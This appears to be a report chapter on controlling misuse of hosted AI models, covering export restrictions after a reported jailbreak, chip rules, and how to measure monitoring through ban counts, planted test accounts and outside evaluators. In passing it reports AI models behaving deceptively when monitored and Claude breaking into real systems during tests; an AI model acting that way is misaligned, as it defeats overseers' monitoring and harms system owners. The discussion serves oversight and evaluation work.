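The government based its case on what a jailbroken model might let foreign intelligence services do. It cited a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that could reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. Officials could also reasonably fear that someone would extend a small jailbreak into a larger one before Anthropic fixed it. Stopping access immediately could prevent irreversible harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and the order can be lifted later.

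Evidence that Anthropic published afterwards weakens this case. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If this is right, the marginal risk from the reported technique was close to zero. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Its tests also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't show what a more determined attacker could have got from Fable.

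The instruction was also badly matched to the threat. It would not have stopped an American criminal, or a foreign one with a stolen American account. But it cut off the Canadian staff of Legion, a legal technology company, and Legion sued. Mayer Brown doubted that the department had the power to treat access to a hosted model as an export, since a bill then before Congress would have granted a power of this kind. No court appears to have settled the question.

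Louise Marie Hurel makes a broader criticism in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a personal commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research body in London. She argues that Washington is "securitising" access to AI. She means that officials present the question as an emergency, which lets a few people decide it without the usual debate and oversight. She accepts that frontier models deserve attention from security agencies and that there are good reasons to give vetted experts more access than the public. But she objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria, because the threshold in the June order is classified, and that those refused access have no clear way to appeal.

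Hurel expects three consequences. Access rules will differ from company to company, because developers and governments are each inventing their own. Other countries will turn to their own models or to open-weight ones, often Chinese, after seeing that the US government can cut off their access overnight. Developers will also be easier to pressure, because each has to negotiate with the White House alone. She contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to models under a published law.

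Her second point matters most for misuse. A foreign company that moves from Claude to an open-weight model on its own servers also loses the protection of the developer's classifiers and investigators. If many do so, a control meant to keep threat actors out could leave more AI use unmonitored. Hurel proposes a shared framework for access, with published criteria for what triggers a review of a model and what makes a partner "trusted". She would also hold the government's own early access to established security principles, and she asks whether a review needs 30 days or whether that was just what the parties could agree on. She concedes that agreeing on standards takes longer than announcing an emergency. Even without agreed standards, the June instruction could have been limited to the reported technique, with a deadline for Anthropic to block it. That would have dealt with the known flaw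 and left most users online.

The Congressional Research Service found that the voluntary scheme also leaves gaps if large developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It suggested that Congress consider whether to require tests by law. Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

Application operators can prepare for another sudden withdrawal of a model. In *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advised companies to plan for losing a model and, where they can, to build in a second one. He also suggested that American companies work out which staff could keep using a model if only US nationals were allowed to.

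### Controls on rented chips since November

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The Commerce Department has thus made know-your-customer checks binding for data centres abroad, but not for the American cloud services that the 2024 draft covered.

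The US government said its new rule on remote access to AI technology was meant to stop companies from getting round existing limits on chip exports (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

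The rule doesn't cover access to a finished model. It also removed a control on exporting the weights of some advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That control was part of a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. As of December 2026, the United States therefore appears to have no general export rule on who may use a hosted model. BIS could still send another company a letter like Anthropic's.

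The rule would also stop few of the people who misuse models. It applies above 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. That limit is low enough to affect a Chinese laboratory that wants to train a large model abroad, but a criminal group needs a few servers at most to run an open-weight model, and can rent them without coming near the limit.

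## Judging whether monitoring works

Monitoring, bans and identity checks all burden honest users, so it matters how much misuse they prevent. The easiest figure to find is the number of accounts a company has banned, but it is a poor measure of how much misuse was prevented.

### What ban counts leave out

Anthropic, which both trains and serves Claude, has published ban counts every half-year since 2024.

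| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. More threat actors may have signed up, Anthropic may have become better at finding them, or the number of users may have grown while the share who misuse Claude stayed the same. Resellers that open accounts in bulk can also inflate the count. A fall is just as hard to interpret, because a company that stops looking for misuse will also ban fewer people.

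The grounds for a ban have changed too. In August 2025, Anthropic said its bans were for violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported countries. This may explain part of the rise during 2025, but not the eightfold jump, because the wording stayed the same in Anthropic's July 2026 figures. Appeals succeeded three times as often after the jump, which suggests the extra bans were less accurate, unless Anthropic also became more lenient on appeals.

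Reports of child sexual abuse material show more clearly how better detection raises a count. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it described only hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. It reported 5,005 pieces in the second half, after adding classifiers. In the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports, of which 2,018 came from a classifier that recognises previously unknown images, which hash matching alone would have missed.

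European law makes some figures easier to compare by prescribing templates for reporting them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows these templates, but it covers only certain features of the Claude.ai website.

### Six better measures

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Share of all requests that pass through the checks and leave a record | A small gap matters a great deal if threat actors find it |
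| Detection rate | Share of planted test cases that the monitoring flags | The testers may be less skilled than real threat actors |
| Time to detection | Time from the first harmful request to the first flag | It leaves out every case that nobody ever found |
| Harm before action | What the threat actor had achieved when the deployer stopped them, such as messages delivered or money taken | Much of the harm happens where the deployer can't see it |
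| Wrongful actions | Share of blocks and bans that fell on innocent customers | Many innocent people never appeal |
| Return rate | Share of banned threat actors who are back within a set time, such as 90 days | It counts only those whom the deployer recognises |

The marketing company from the earlier example could work out several of these for its customs-fee case. It froze the ring's mail 35 minutes after the first message, by which time 2,000 messages had gone out. Of the nine accounts it froze, one belonged to a florist and two to people who never replied, so between one and three of the freezes were wrongful. To find the return rate, it would have to spend the next few months comparing new sign-ups with the ring's details.

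Appeals are a poor way to measure wrongful bans, so a deployer should also re-examine a random sample of bans. If it reviews 200 and finds four mistakes, its estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 5%. For a company with 11.4 million bans, each percentage point would mean 114,000 wrongly banned accounts.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a large gap in coverage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking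 and logging, so reviewers received no flags.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps it didn't know about.

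A ban count would not reveal requests that a deployer's classifiers never scored. The deployer is more likely to find them if it compares the number of requests its model served with the number the classifiers scored. If the model served 1 million requests and the classifiers scored 920,000, coverage is 92%, and someone should find out where the other 80,000 came from.

The same platforms had a second failure. A few contractors obtained an API key and used models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access had been open for several weeks. If a company measures time to detection from when it hears about a problem, it will appear to detect misuse much faster than it does.

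### An example with forty planted accounts

Suppose the marketing company hires testers to open 40 accounts and behave like fraudsters, sending scam emails only to inboxes that the testers control. The company warns the model's developer beforehand, since the developer might otherwise suspend the company. The staff who review alerts don't know which accounts are tests. After two weeks the monitoring has caught 30 of the 40, a detection rate of 75%.

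With so few tests, luck could have moved the result several points in either direction. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, includes every true rate p that is reasonably compatible with the result:

|0.75 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/40)

This holds for values of p from about 60% to 86%. If the company changes its rules and catches 34 of 40 next time, chance could easily explain the improvement. With 400 tests and 300 caught, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 79%. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and forty accounts that follow one script are closer to a single test repeated forty times.

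The average can hide large differences between methods. Perhaps 20 of the testers asked for a scam email outright, and the monitoring caught 19 of them. The other 20 asked for it in harmless-looking pieces, and the monitoring caught 11. If nine in ten real fraudsters use the second method, the company should expect to catch about 59% of all fraudsters, not the average of 75%.

Incomplete coverage lowers the figure further. If a fifth of the company's traffic goes through an old feature that nobody monitors, and fraud is spread evenly, then a company that detects 75% of the fraud in the rest catches only 60% overall. Fraudsters who discover the old feature will move there, and the overall rate will fall even though the test result stays the same.

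Real threat actors may also evade monitoring better than testers do for other reasons. Testers mostly use tricks that the company or its consultants already know, and they stop when their contract ends. A criminal can keep changing the wording until something works, as de3u's users did on Azure. A criminal can also buy a stolen account with years of normal activity, whereas test accounts are usually new. Threat actors who remain on a service after months of bans are the ones its monitoring is worst at catching.

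Some real offenders are careless and easier to catch than a professional tester. The 75% is therefore most useful for comparing successive versions of the monitoring, using fresh tests each time so that staff don't learn to recognise the old ones.

### What NIST found about current practice

Few deployers publish measures like these, and NIST's work on monitoring suggests some reasons. For NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants in all. One was for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts, and the largest for members of NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted what participants had said by theme, and the results fell into six categories of monitoring:

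- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service stays reliable across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether people find the system transparent and its output good
- security: whether it is protected against attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

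The same event is often both misuse, which falls under security, and a violation of the company's terms of service, which falls under compliance. If separate teams handle security and compliance, each may assume that the other is watching for fraudsters.

Several of the gaps affect misuse directly. Rao and colleagues found little tracking of terms-of-service violations and an immature system for sharing information. Participants didn't know when to pass a finding up or down the supply chain, or where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They had no agreed standards to monitor against, and they struggled to combine logs from systems spread over many machines.

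Participants also lacked good reference data, meaning cases with known answers. A deployer needs such cases to calculate a detection rate, and can create some by planting tests. But participants warned that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it (Goodhart's law). For example, a team rewarded for its detection rate has a reason to choose easy tests.

The document records what practitioners and researchers considered difficult, so it can't show how common each problem is. Little of it deals with misuse in particular. The one barrier it lists specifically under security is that AI models may behave deceptively when monitored, which is a problem with the model rather than its users.

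*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how organisations plan for, identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable. On identifying risks, it finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature because a model's abilities depend on its prompts, tools and surroundings. A deployer without such a list will have trouble designing planted tests because it won't know what its testers should try.

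### Where excluded users go

Even accurate measures describe only what happens on one service, so they miss displacement, which is when misuse moves elsewhere. In an invented example, a deployer bans 100 fraudsters. Of these, 40 open new accounts, 10 return with stolen keys, 30 switch to an open-weight model and 20 give up. If the deployer recognises half of the 50 who came back, it will appear to have got rid of 75 people, when it stopped only 20. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures.

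The best evidence of displacement concerns stolen accounts and resellers, because deployers can see both. One ShinyHunters attacker spent weeks using a stolen AI key. Anthropic also describes a suspected member of the group who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Chinese laboratories got large-scale access to Claude through resellers. These cases show that banned users have other ready ways to get access, but not how many use them after a ban.

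There is less direct evidence about open-weight models, which one participant in the NIST workshops called "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". In the chikungunya case, the biology platform displaced individual requests by sending a question to a more permissive model when Claude would refuse it.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. The gap can be smaller for particular tasks, as with the software flaws that both Kimi K2.7 and Claude Fable 5 found. Many threat actors may not need the strongest model. Apart from one distillation case, the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable or Mythos. The report covers selected cases, but it suggests that a model some months behind would be good enough for much of this misuse.

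A ban can still be worthwhile if the person has to spend weeks setting up a replacement, pay for expensive hardware or accept worse results. Bans matter most for the few tasks that only the newest models can do, where a few months' delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws those models find.

Someone can often still monitor an open-weight model, depending on where it runs.

| Where the model runs | What the host can monitor | What the host can't see |
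| --- | --- | --- |
| A cloud platform's ready-made service | Prompts, answers, accounts, payments and the model's internal signals | Often, which of a customer's own users sent a request |
| A company's own servers | All of these, plus tool actions and user logins | What people do with the answers elsewhere |
| A server that a customer rents | The customer's identity, payments and computing use, and complaints about attacks from that server | Usually, prompts and answers |
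| The threat actor's own computer | Nothing, because there is no separate host | Everything |

Cloud platforms that host open-weight models have everything they need for good monitoring, and can plant test accounts as any other deployer can.

Deployers can look for displacement by sharing indicators from banned accounts and counting how many of the same actors appear on another service within a few months. Investigators can also track the price of stolen or resold access, which should rise if bans are making access scarce, although growing demand would have the same effect.

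### Who can check from outside

So far the deployer has been assessing its own monitoring. Outsiders can test some of it without internal access, as Proofpoint's researchers did when they built phishing sites on Lovable and nobody stopped them. Business customers that keep their own conversation logs can compare them with the alerts they receive. Regulators may have legal powers to demand records. The most detailed checks, however, require the company to give an evaluator internal access.

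METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done this for Anthropic, though it examined misbehaviour by the models themselves rather than misuse by users. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that such misbehaviour posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

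The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is still a fairly weak check, because evaluators who read only a company's own account can find errors in its reasoning but can't easily find evidence it left out.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

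Giving outside reviewers deeper access can make their published findings harder to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. A review of misuse monitoring would have the same problem, because details of how a company catches threat actors would also help those actors avoid detection.

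Preparing for an outside review can reveal gaps in a company's own search before the evaluator has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. These incidents concerned the model's behaviour rather than misuse by users, but a search for misuse can miss part of the logs in the same way.

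To check its misuse monitoring, a deployer could let an evaluator design the planted tests, choose which bans to re-examine, and compare the traffic the model served with the traffic the classifiers checked. The evaluator could publish the resulting rates without revealing how the detection works. A small application operator can't host a resident team, but it can pay a security tester for a few days to open accounts and misuse them, and ask someone who wasn't involved in the original decisions to review its recent bans.
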